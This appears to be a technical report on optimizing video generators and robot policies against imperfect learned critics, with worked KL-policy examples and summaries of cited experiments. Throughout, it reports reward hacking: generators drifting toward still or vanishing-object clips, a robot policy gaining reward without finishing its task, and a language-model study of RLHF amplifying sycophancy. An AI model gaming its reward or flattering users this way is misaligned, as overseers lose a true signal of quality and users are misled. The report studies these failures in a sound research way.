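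In a small human study of 15 scenes, people rated clips from 1 to 5 on physical plausibility and on whether the described event took place. For plausibility, WMReward's choices averaged 4.00 and SPAR's 4.08, compared with 3.66 for randomly chosen clips. For the event, WMReward's choices averaged 4.21 and SPAR's 4.32, compared with 3.84 for the random clips. If WMReward had mainly been choosing still clips, its event rating should have been lower than that of the random clips. GeoPhys's choices scored about the same as the random clips on both ratings.

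Sudden events remain a problem for all the methods that use V-JEPA 2. The WMReward paper acknowledges that its score mixes physics with other perceptual factors, and that selection often failed to help with abrupt events such as a match bursting a balloon. SPAR handles such events by reducing the penalty for brief spikes in prediction error. In its main error term, the two worst of a clip's five windows count for 2% each and the other three for 32% each. A real burst therefore avoids a large penalty, but so does a balloon that vanishes for no reason. Yoo and colleagues' method instead scores a video by its worst window alone.

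## What optimization does with an imperfect critic

Every critic described so far makes mistakes, but training magnifies some of them and is barely affected by others. The damage a mistake does depends more on whether the mistaken score is high or low compared with the scores of the policy's other outputs than on how often the critic makes that mistake.

### The best policy for a given score

The standard training objective rewards high scores and charges the policy for moving away from its starting version:

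objective = average score − β × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p₀(x) is the probability of clip x under the starting policy and p(x) its probability under the new one, then

KL = average of ln(p(x) / p₀(x)) over the new policy's clips

An unchanged policy has a KL of zero. If a generator now produces only one kind of clip, which used to make up 10% of its output, its KL is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The constant β sets how heavily KL is penalized, so a larger 1/β means stronger optimization.

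Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring output. This would happen even if the scores were perfectly accurate. A video generator would answer a prompt with the same clip every time.

With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few steps. If r(x) is the clip's score, both parts of the objective fit into one average over the new policy's clips:

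objective = −β × average of ln( p(x) / (p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)) )

The product p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) isn't a set of probabilities, because its total over all clips, Z, usually isn't 1. Dividing by Z fixes that and defines a new policy:

p\*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

In terms of p\*, the objective becomes

objective = β ln Z − β × (KL between p and p\*)

The first term is the same for every p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when p equals p\*. Under the best policy, each clip's probability is therefore its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

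The formula also shows why DPO can train a generator without a separate score. Solving it for r gives r = β ln(p\*/p₀) + β ln Z. The β ln Z term is the same for two clips made from one prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares them.

### Growth in correct and faulty clips together

In this invented example, a generator makes three kinds of clip for one prompt, and the critic can't distinguish correct clips from nearly still ones. The optimization strength, 1/β, is 5.

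| Kind of clip | Share before | Score | Share × exp(5 × score) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 0.6 | 2.01 | 22% |
| Nearly still | 20% | 0.6 | 4.02 | 44% |
| Moving but wrong | 70% | 0.3 | 3.14 | 34% |

The success rate and the share of nearly still clips have both more than doubled, so a developer who tracks only the success rate would see only the improvement. Correct clips and still clips both replaced moving but wrong clips because the critic scored them higher, though it never scored a still clip above a correct one.

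A generator that made only correct clips would do worse on this objective. Its average score would be 0.6 and its penalty 0.2 × 2.3, leaving 0.14. The mixture in the table has an average score of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.05, leaving about 0.44. The added penalty for abandoning 90% of the old output is larger than the gain in average score.

When optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula reduces to a simple rule:

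new share / old share ≈ 1 + (mean score of that kind − overall mean score) / β

In this limit, a kind of clip becomes more common exactly when its mean score exceeds the overall mean, which is 0.39 in the example. Faulty clips can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successful ones. If the still clips scored only 0.45, the overall mean would be 0.36, and their share would continue to grow. The comparison applies within one prompt, since a generator can't replace a bad clip of a waterfall with a good clip of a teapot.

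In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the same rule for language models that agree with users' false beliefs. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a false belief, then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it scored higher and less common on the others, as the rule predicts.

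Shapira and colleagues also show how reasonable human choices can produce such a gap. If people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the critic learns them perfectly, the difference in score between two kinds of output is the average log-odds of people preferring one to the other. Suppose people choose a flawless still clip over a moving clip with a glitch 75% of the time. The critic then scores the still clip about 1.1 points higher, which is ln(0.75/0.25). Each choice may be sensible, since the still clip contains fewer errors, but a critic trained on these choices rewards the generator for avoiding movement.

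### When success starts to fall

As optimization gets stronger, exp(r/β) gives more weight to the highest scores, and the averages matter less. Suppose that three-quarters of the still clips in the example now score 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the rest score 0.8, perhaps because their pictures are especially sharp. The still clips then average 0.575, slightly below the correct clips' 0.6.

| Strength (1/β) | Average score | Correct | Nearly still | Moving but wrong |
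|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 21% | 47% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 18% | 76% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 4% | 96% | under 1% |

The score rises with each row of the table, while success rises and then collapses. At first, both correct and still clips replace the low-scoring ones. Once few of those are left, the still clips that score 0.8 start to replace the correct ones. This second stage never happens in the earlier version of the example, because correct and still clips have equal scores. They stay in a ratio of one to two, and success levels off at 33%.

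Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed this rise and fall in a 2023 language-model experiment that used a fixed reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which a higher score means a lower true reward. By that definition, a generator whose successes and still clips are both increasing isn't overoptimized yet, although its still clips may already be a serious problem.

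An imperfect critic doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that true quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which outputs the errors favor. For example, if the critic scored every clip 0.2 too high, the error would not affect selection or training.

Choosing the best of several clips can cause the same decline without any training. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers scores that follow bell curves. If correct outputs have the higher mean but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with the number of samples and then falls. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

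n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 for correct clips and 0.10 for wrong ones. If the means differ by 0.15, the formula gives about 90 clips. If they differ by 0.10, it gives only about 7, so 16 clips could already be too many to choose from. These are approximate turning points, and accuracy may peak at somewhat different numbers.

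A KL penalty can't always prevent the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a critic's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extremely large errors aren't rare enough, some policies can get arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured seemed to have lighter tails, in which case the penalty can work. A critic that scores from 0 to 1 can't make arbitrarily large errors, so this worst case doesn't apply to it, but the table above shows that its success rate can still collapse.

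### Blind spots behind a good average

A critic's overall accuracy depends on which failures are common in the test. Suppose the failures are of two kinds, A and B, and λ is the share that belong to A. The overall AUC is then a weighted average:

AUC against all failures = λ × (AUC against A) + (1 − λ) × (AUC against B)

This holds exactly, because AUC counts pairs of one success and one failure, and each failure belongs to one kind or the other.

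In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer, a reward model that watches video of robots, to score a robot's attempts to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In 72 of the 424 failures, the robot opened the upper drawer instead. The other 352 mostly made little progress. Robometer distinguished these 352 from successes with an AUC of 0.914, but its AUC for the wrong-drawer failures was only 0.539, barely above chance. Because wrong-drawer failures were only 17% of the total, the overall AUC was still 0.850. It would have been about 0.76 even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success.

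Training also makes the average out of date. In the first invented example, the critic starts with an AUC of 0.89, counting each tie as half. Most failures at that point are moving but wrong, and the critic ranks all of those correctly. After training, most failures are nearly still. The same critic's AUC on the generator's new output is 0.72, because the generator now makes fewer of the clips the critic could judge.

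*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a related problem in language models, where a critic learns from the starting policy's outputs but has to score outputs that become less like them as training continues. The paper proposes retraining the critic periodically, giving more weight to the examples that the current policy is most likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chat.

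In *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues found that low error during the critic's own training does not guarantee low regret either. Regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best achievable one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for comparisons. A critic's pairwise error alone is not enough to calculate a limit on regret that holds for every problem.

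If the first example included a fourth kind of clip, a glitch that appears once in 1,000 clips and should score 0 but that the critic scores 1.0, the critic's mean squared error would rise by only 0.001. But under the reweighting formula, the best policy would produce the glitch in 1.6% of its clips with 1/β at 5, and in 91% with 1/β at 20.

### Where the formula stops applying

Multiplying a probability of zero by any number leaves zero, so the formula can only change how common existing behaviors are. But fine-tuning adjusts weights that affect many outputs at once and can create behavior that the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues, who tested the formula in robot experiments, therefore treat it as a first approximation when training adjusts the whole network. A developer who applies the formula to a sample of clips may also miss rare glitches, since a sample of 500 has about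 a 61% chance of containing no example of a glitch that occurs once in 1,000 clips.

The formula also describes the end point of training, which an actual run may never reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO. In the simplest version of its model, the push toward an output is the output's current probability multiplied by its advantage. The probability of a rare output therefore grows very slowly at first, even when the critic badly overrates it. With GRPO groups of eight clips, fewer than 1% of groups would contain the one-in-1,000 glitch. A short run might hardly change the glitch's frequency, even though the best policy for the same scores would produce it most of the time.

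Some scoring errors can help training. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall for a long time around mediocre outputs if the policy already produces them more often than excellent ones. Scoring the mediocre outputs too low can then speed up learning. This might justify giving a nearly still clip a lower score than its physical plausibility warrants, although their proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact updates. They also adjusted ranking accuracy to count harmful errors more heavily. The adjusted measure usually predicted language-model training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

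GRPO doesn't produce exactly the policy in the formula. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) traces the difference to two features. GRPO divides scores by their spread within the group, and its penalty behaves like a KL divergence averaged over the starting policy's outputs instead of the new policy's. GRPO still favors outputs that score higher than others in their group, but not by the amounts the formula gives. In groups of two, the size of the gap between the scores has no effect, only which output scored higher.

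*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a very accurate critic provides little training signal if its scores barely vary across the policy's outputs. GRPO partly offsets this weakness by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, which enlarges small differences, including noise.

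## Training video generators on critics' scores

After a team trains a generator on a critic's score, a higher score shows only that the training algorithm worked. To find out whether the videos improved, the team needs a measure that wasn't used in the reward. Even that measure can mislead if it shares the critic's flaws, such as a preference for still clips.

### Training on human preferences

*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes Cosmos-Predict2.5, a generator meant for robotics and self-driving cars. NVIDIA trained the two-billion-parameter version with GRPO on VideoReward, using groups of eight clips. The table gives VideoReward's scores for the final model before and after 256 training steps.

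| VideoReward score | Text prompt, before | Text prompt, after | Starting image, before | Starting image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with prompt | 1.69 | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Motion quality | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Visual quality | −0.01 | 0.18 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Sum | 1.23 | 1.74 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

These scores come from the reward itself, so they are not independent evidence. The sum rose by 0.51 with text prompts but by only 0.21 with a starting image, possibly because a text prompt lets the generator choose the scene and lighting, which an image already fixes. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from choosing scenes that VideoReward scores highly.

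NVIDIA also asked people to choose between clips made before and after training. These votes are independent of VideoReward, and in every setting people preferred the trained generator on average. But people compared the videos as a whole, so they could have chosen a clip because it was sharper, even if its physics was no better.

To limit reward hacking, NVIDIA continued the generator's ordinary training on the clips in the fine-tuning dataset while also training it on VideoReward's scores. Unlike a KL penalty, this second objective compares the generator with footage, so a generator that drifts toward strange textures or frozen scenes should do worse on it. NVIDIA reports that this reduced reward hacking and refers to a separate paper for the details.

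In a more informative experiment, Li and colleagues, who built IsoVRBench, trained one generator, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, separately on three critics and scored the results on VBench-2.0, which was not used in the rewards. One critic was VideoReward, and the team had trained the other two on its edited pairs. In the table below, "Edited pairs" is the critic that started from an ordinary VLM, and "Both" is the one that started from VideoReward and so also learned from human preferences.

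The average VBench-2.0 score rose with all three critics, but it combines 18 dimensions, some of which fell. The table shows the average and the dimensions most relevant here.

| VBench-2.0 dimension | Before | VideoReward | Edited pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| Mechanics | 64.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Material | 58.3 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
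| Thermotics (effects of heat and cold) | 55.3 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Motion Rationality | 44.8 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 41.4 |
| Motion Order Understanding | 19.9 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Instance Preservation | 91.9 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Multi-View Consistency | 30.7 | 33.4 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| Diversity | 47.6 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 81.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from Multi-View Consistency, which tests whether a scene keeps its shape as the camera moves, and Diversity, which uses only ten prompts. Excluding those two, the generator's average score was 48.3 before training and 49.0, 47.9 and 48.5 after.

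The score for Mechanics, the dimension closest to this report's subject, fell by 9 to 12 points with every critic. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because the dimension has only 57 videos and each fall amounts to five to seven of them. All three falls are also measured from the same starting score, so if that score was high by chance, all three critics would appear to do damage. The average across Mechanics, Material and Thermotics was 59.3 before training and 54.2, 55.2 and 58.8 after training with each critic. The safest conclusion is that none of the critics improved performance across these three areas of physics overall.

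The critic trained on both kinds of data was the best at recognizing shuffled clips, but the generator trained with it scored lowest on showing movements in the order the prompt asked for. A likely explanation is that generators rarely make shuffled clips. If all eight clips in a group have their frames in a sensible order, the critic's ability to detect shuffling doesn't make their scores differ, so GRPO can't learn from it.

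Li and colleagues also asked people to compare the three trained generators on 80 prompts. The generator trained on the edited-pairs critic won 55.4% of comparisons, the one trained on both kinds of data won 51.2%, and the one trained on VideoReward won 43.3%. These votes are independent of the rewards, but they can't show that any of the training helped, because the original generator wasn't among the choices. The team had every comparison judged three times, and any two of those judgments agreed only 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

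The runs included a KL penalty, but every ten steps the algorithm replaced the reference version with a more recent one. Over the 300 steps before the human study, the penalty therefore limited how fast the generator could change, but not how much it could change in total.

### Motion collapse

Neither VBench-2.0 nor overall preference votes directly score how much motion a clip contains. *GraftOOD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured motion and found that it could nearly disappear.

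They trained Wan2.1-1.3B to raise its score from HPSv3, a critic that predicts which images people prefer. HPSv3 scores frames one at a time, and a clip's reward was the average score of its top-scoring 30% of frames. They tried three training algorithms. Flash-GRPO is a version of GRPO that needs less compute, while DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR work without calculating the probability of each noise-removal step. Dynamic Degree, in the last column, is a VBench measure of motion based on how far things in the picture move between frames.

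| Training | HPSv3 (the reward) | VideoReward's motion quality | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | −0.34 | 48.6 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | −0.43 | 28.7 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 0.21 | 14.2 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 0.47 | 4.9 |

Algorithms that raised the reward more produced videos with less motion. This makes sense for HPSv3, which scores frames separately, so it can't reward motion but can penalize the blur that motion often causes.

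The VideoReward scores in the middle column are more worrying. VideoReward processes whole clips and had no role in this training, so a developer could reasonably have used its motion-quality score as an independent check. Yet it gave its highest score to the generator whose videos had almost stopped moving. The score from VisionReward, another video reward model that the team held back from training, also rose, from 1.26 to 5.11 with FlowAWR. An evaluator that is a separate network from the critic used in training can still share its bias.

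Fu and colleagues then trained directly on VideoReward's motion-quality score. The score rose and Dynamic Degree fell, so motion collapse can happen even when the critic doesn't score frames separately. This also makes the Cosmos-Predict2.5 results harder to interpret, because a rise in the same score could reflect better motion or just less motion.

Adding a reward for measured motion to HPSv3 reduced the decline in Dynamic Degree but did not prevent it. The team's own method, GraftOOD, instead trains the generator to imitate stored videos, mostly from stronger generators such as Seedance and Kling. These videos replace four of the eight clips in one-sixth of the training groups. With FlowAWR, this restored Dynamic Degree to 44.4 while HPSv3 remained at 7.32, well above its starting value. Using the videos in half the groups raised Dynamic Degree further, to 48.7, but lowered HPSv3 to 6.68.

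Dynamic Degree is independent of the reward in these experiments, but it measures the amount of motion, not its plausibility. When Fu and colleagues combined the examples with Flash-GRPO, Dynamic Degree reached 58.3, the highest figure. In one of that generator's clips, a dinosaur and a kitten playing basketball lose their shape, and this distortion moves pixels just as running does. The team acknowledges this and leaves open whether its method improves physics.

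### Checking bodies in a physics simulator

Some researchers have tried to avoid the biases of preference critics by measuring physical quantities. *PhyMotion* (2026) does this for videos of people. A program reconstructs the person's body in three dimensions, and a physics simulator estimates the forces needed to make that body move as it does in the clip. The reward is the average of three scores:

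- **movement**, which falls if joints turn too fast or bend too far, or if parts of the body pass through each other
- **contact**, which falls if feet slide, sink into the ground or float, or if the person should topple over
- **forces**, which falls if the motion would need implausibly strong muscles, large impacts or unusual effort

A person who stands upright and motionless would avoid nearly all of these penalties. The researchers trained two 1.3-billion-parameter generators on this physics-based reward, and Dynamic Degree, a measure of motion, fell by 35% in Causal Forcing and 55% in FastWan. It fell by only 10% when they trained Causal Forcing with the same settings on VideoReward's preference-based motion-quality score.

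Some of the lost motion was probably bad motion, such as jitter. To find out whether the generator had also begun to avoid difficult actions, the researchers had Gemini judge whether clips from the first generator showed the action in the prompt. After training, the share that showed it in full rose from 13.9% to 21.5%, and the share that didn't show it at all fell from 45.7% to 42.3%. Three people also judged the pace of 500 clips. The share they found too fast or jittery fell from 10% to 4%, and the share they found too slow rose from 3% to 8%. So training didn't simply make the clips static, although the paper shows some in which the generator suppressed or simplified a hard movement.

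The most independent evidence comes from human viewers, who compared clips from several generators on body structure, balance and naturalness. Training raised the first generator's Elo rating from 1553 to 1621, so the trained version should win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Training also moved it slightly ahead of Wan2.2-14B, a much larger generator. This is better evidence of improved motion than there is for any of the preference-trained generators, because viewers judged specific physical qualities and the comparison included the original generator.

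Human judgments are also biased. In the paper's earlier study of 1,200 pairs, Dynamic Degree correlated at −0.135 with people's choices, so they slightly favored calmer clips. A generator could gain some votes by producing less motion, which is why the separate check on completed actions matters. VideoReward can't have helped much in finding the same improvements, because training on its motion-quality score raised that score from 1.24 to 1.55 but raised PhyMotion's overall score only from 0.871 to 0.878.

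In one experiment, training on any one of the reward's three scores (contact, movement or force) lowered the plausibility rating from VideoPhy-2's judge. After 120 steps of training on the contact score alone, that score rose from 0.739 to 0.772, but the movement and force scores fell, and the judge's rating fell from 4.06 to 3.74. Training on all three scores together raised the rating slightly, to 4.12.

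PhyMotion also scores the reconstructed body rather than the video itself. The reconstruction program assumes a normal human body, so it can turn a distorted arm into a plausible one and hide the error. The researchers tested the reward on 50 badly distorted clips and 50 clean ones, and it still separated them with an AUC of 0.91. A larger gap is that the reward doesn't model objects. A hand could pass through a ball without lowering the score, and the paper shows failures of this kind after training.

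### Training on prediction error

A reward based on V-JEPA 2's prediction error tends to favor still clips, and *PAVXploreRL* tries to cancel that bias. It trains a world model that predicts what a robot's camera will record after a series of actions. A version of V-JEPA 2 adapted to robots makes its own prediction from the same actions, and the reward compares the two predictions.

For the correction, V-JEPA 2 makes a second prediction, of what would happen if the robot did nothing. If E is the difference between the generated clip and a prediction, then

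reward = −E(actual actions) + λ × E(no action)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5. A clip in which the arm moves differs by 0.40 from the prediction for the actual actions and by 0.50 from the no-action prediction. Its reward is −0.40 + 0.25, or −0.15. A nearly still clip differs by 0.35 and 0.05, so its reward is −0.35 + 0.025, or about −0.33. Without the second term, the still clip would have won.

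A glitch such as a vanishing cup also makes a clip differ from the no-action prediction, which the correction rewards. But if the glitch increases both differences equally, the first term subtracts at least as much as the second adds, because λ is at most 1.

Where the team had real recordings of the same actions, the reward also compared the generated frames with the real ones. Most of the paper's final measures therefore overlap with the reward, including image similarity, which the reward uses directly, and V-JEPA 2's own error. The most independent measure compares motion in the generated and real videos. On recordings from the AgiBot robot, the average motion error fell from 0.346 to 0.306, and the agreement in direction rose from 0.203 to 0.231, where 1 would be perfect. Reducing the amount of motion alone would be unlikely to improve the agreement in direction, so the world model probably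 did learn something about how the scene moves, though the agreement is still low.

*PhysForce* trains a generator that lets a user push an object or blow wind across a scene. After ordinary training on examples, the researchers continued with the prediction-error reward, computed only on the parts of the picture that should respond to a force. They used a filter, called the Dynamic Gate, instead of a correction. It removes clips that are still, move too much or look degraded, and the algorithm compares the rest with one another.

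The gate withholds the reward from a still clip but doesn't penalize it, and a clip just above the gate's minimum motion can still win. The table compares the generator before this stage with the full method and with versions that each lack one part. The first two columns show results on new scenes. The last shows how well the moving areas overlap with those in reference videos, on scenes like the training examples.

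| Version | Motion follows the force's direction | Strength of motion | Overlap with reference motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.625 | 2.06 | 0.538 |
| Full method | 0.782 | 2.49 | 0.614 |
| Without the gate | 0.621 | 2.21 | 0.519 |
| Error averaged over the whole picture | 0.592 | 1.54 | 0.545 |
| Without real-world scenes in training | 0.622 | 0.89 | 0.365 |

The gate clearly helped, since training without it improved neither direction nor overlap. But motion in the version without the gate was slightly stronger than before reward training, so in this run the gate may have helped more by removing unstable or ugly clips than by keeping the videos from becoming still.

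The last two versions lost motion even though both had the gate, which sets a minimum level of motion. When the reward averaged the prediction error over the whole picture, the strength of motion fell by a quarter, perhaps because large static backgrounds are easy to predict. When the team left out the 100 real-world videos it used for this stage, motion fell by more than half. These results support PAVXploreRL's warning about static clips and show that the gate doesn't remove the pressure to reduce motion.

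All three measures in the table are separate from V-JEPA's error. By contrast, the paper measures picture quality with VBench, which also supplies the gate. In a study with 150 people, PhysForce scored 1.02 points higher than the best competing method for physical consistency on a five-point scale. That comparison covers the whole system, so it can't show how much the reward contributed.

### Rewarding a law of motion

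A reward based on a textbook physics formula should be harder to exploit than a critic's score. *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with NewtonRewards on five simple motions: free fall, horizontal and angled throws, and sliding up or down a ramp. In each, the forces stay the same while the object moves, so its acceleration should be constant.

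A network called RAFT estimates optical flow, meaning how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. If φ(t) is the flow at frame t, constant acceleration means that φ grows or shrinks by the same amount each time. The penalty measures departures from this:

motion penalty = ‖φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1)‖²

If a falling ball moves 2, 4 and then 6 pixels, the result is 6 − 8 + 2, or zero. If it moves 2, 4 and then 5 pixels, the result is −1, and squaring it gives a penalty of 1.

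A ball that doesn't move also gets a penalty of zero. So does one that drifts upward at a steady speed, because the formula contains no value for gravity and no preferred direction. Le and colleagues calculate the penalty over the whole frame, which may even penalize correct motion more than stillness. As a ball falls, pixels at its edges switch between moving and not moving, which can add to the penalty even when the fall is perfect, while an empty scene has no such edges.

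The paper adds a second term, which it calls mass conservation:

mass penalty = average over frames of ‖z(generated) − z(simulated)‖²

Here z is V-JEPA 2's description of a frame's content. This term compares the generated video with a simulated video of the correct event, so an object that disappears makes the two videos differ. The term doesn't measure mass, despite its name. The total penalty is a weighted sum of both terms.

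Le and colleagues started with the generator Open-Sora, which they had already trained on 50,000 simulated clips. They report that when they then used the motion penalty alone, the generator reached the trivial solution of driving velocities to zero, and objects vanished. The paper shows this in sample frames but doesn't say how many clips it affected. There is also something odd in the error measurements, where lower is better in every column.

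| Training | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before NewtonRewards | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Both penalties | 0.096 | 0.263 | 3.04 |
| Motion penalty only | 0.106 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Mass penalty only | 0.111 | 0.279 | 3.33 |

The version with vanishing objects has by far the lowest acceleration error, so anyone who judged physical correctness by that measure alone would have chosen it.

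The paper's formula for acceleration helps explain this. It divides by the time between frames twice, which at 16 frames per second multiplies position errors by 256. If an object is out of place by 0.01 in a single frame, less than a tenth of the average position error, the acceleration at that moment is off by 5.1. A smooth but wrong motion can therefore score better than a roughly correct one that jitters.

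The motion penalty alone also slightly improved position and velocity, which would be surprising if most objects had vanished, so the collapse may have affected only some clips.

These measurements are only partly independent of the reward. Le and colleagues tracked each object with a different program, SAM2, and compared its path with the simulated one. But the acceleration error measures nearly the same thing as the motion penalty, and the mass penalty already pushes the video toward the simulated result. Position and velocity errors are better tests, and using both penalties improved them by 12% and 6%, respectively.

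A direct comparison with the correct video doesn't guarantee correct motion either. The team also tried three rewards from an earlier project, PISA, which compare a generated clip's optical flow, depth or object outlines with those of the simulated version. The optical-flow reward reduced the acceleration error by 18% but slightly increased the velocity error. The depth reward increased both errors.

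Le and colleagues also tested conditions outside the training range. Ramps were as steep as 60 degrees, compared with at most 45 in training, and objects slid uphill at 4 to 5 meters per second instead of 3 to 4. Objects also fell from greater heights and flew faster or at steeper angles, and some ramps had more or less friction. With both penalties, the position error in these conditions fell from 0.130 to 0.121, the velocity error from 0.423 to 0.382, and the acceleration error from 6.15 to 5.16.

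The improvement carried over to new heights, speeds and slopes, but even after training, all three errors were larger under these unfamiliar conditions than the original generator's errors under familiar ones. The tests also used the same five motions, the same simulator and a fixed camera, so they provide little evidence about collisions or liquids.

Collisions would be a particular problem for this reward, because a real ball's acceleration changes abruptly when it bounces. Even the free-fall clips may include a collision, when the object lands. An object dropped from 1.5 meters, the greatest height in training, lands after 0.55 seconds, or about nine frames, and each clip has 32 frames. If the landing is in the clip, the motion penalty lowers the reward for it even when the motion is correct.

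Rewards based on physical laws can therefore be fooled, because a law such as constant acceleration rules out some motions but doesn't require that anything move or even exist. The comparison with a simulated answer kept the objects from vanishing, but nobody has such an answer for an arbitrary prompt. The formula's advantage is that its loophole can be found before training. Setting φ to zero on paper shows that a frozen video gets a perfect score, whereas Fu and colleagues had to train a generator to discover how far VideoReward's motion-quality score would rise as the motion disappeared.

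## Training robot policies on visual reward models

Training a robot by trial and error requires telling the algorithm which attempts went well. A programmer can write a rule for this. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) counted a robot arm's attempt to put a lid on a pot as successful if the gripper ended within about three centimeters of a fixed point. That rule works only while the pot stays in the same place, and every new task needs a new rule. The other traditional option is to have a person judge each attempt. A critic that receives the camera footage and an instruction such as "cover the pot with the lid" could replace both the rule and the person for any task that can be described in a sentence.

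### RoboReward and Robometer

Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a critic trained on them has few failures to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failed examples from successful ones. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short and kept the original instruction. Adding real attempts that people had scored gave them 45,072 training examples. They used these to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, with four and eight billion parameters, to score an attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

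On 2,831 test episodes checked by people, the larger model's scores were off by an average of 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini was nearly as accurate, at 0.69, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, was off by 0.91. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

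| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Pull a drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Some of Gemini's errors were basic. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but Gemini gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, Gemini wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box.

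In simulation, policies also succeeded more often when their critic was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports choosing critics by their accuracy, but it doesn't show what the policies did when they failed.

Robometer, released in March 2026, learns from real failures as well. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. They labeled each frame of a successful demonstration with the fraction of the video that had passed, so the fourth of eight frames has a progress of 0.5. Failed attempts can't be labeled this way because progress can rise and fall, so the critic learns from comparisons instead. It receives two videos and one instruction and picks the video that does better. The pairs include a success and a failure at the same task, a video and a partly rewound copy, and a video that matches the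 instruction and one of a different task.

Robometer, a critic built on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame. Liang and colleagues tested it on new footage from three institutions and measured its rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs a critic ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Robometer scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels scored 0.31, so most of the advantage came from the comparisons and the real failures.

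Robometer also did better in real training. In at most 45 minutes, it raised a general-purpose policy's success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and didn't rise with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues blame failures in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object. RoboReward often gave these its highest score, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

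Robometer's training pairs for instruction following come from different tasks sampled across the whole dataset. A critic trained on them can learn to reject a video of a robot folding a towel when the instruction is to open a drawer, but it may not learn to tell one drawer from another.

### Reward without success

Gumbsch and colleagues show that training can fail when the critic has not been prepared for the task. In a simulated task called Assemble-Nut, a robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL judged whether the task was complete, and the policy was trained with those judgments as its reward. The reward rose, but the policy never completed the task.

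The critic rewarded the robot too early, for example while it was still picking up the nut. Among clips cut from demonstrations, the critic classified 5.3% of those showing an unfinished task as successful, but only 0.6% of those showing a finished one.

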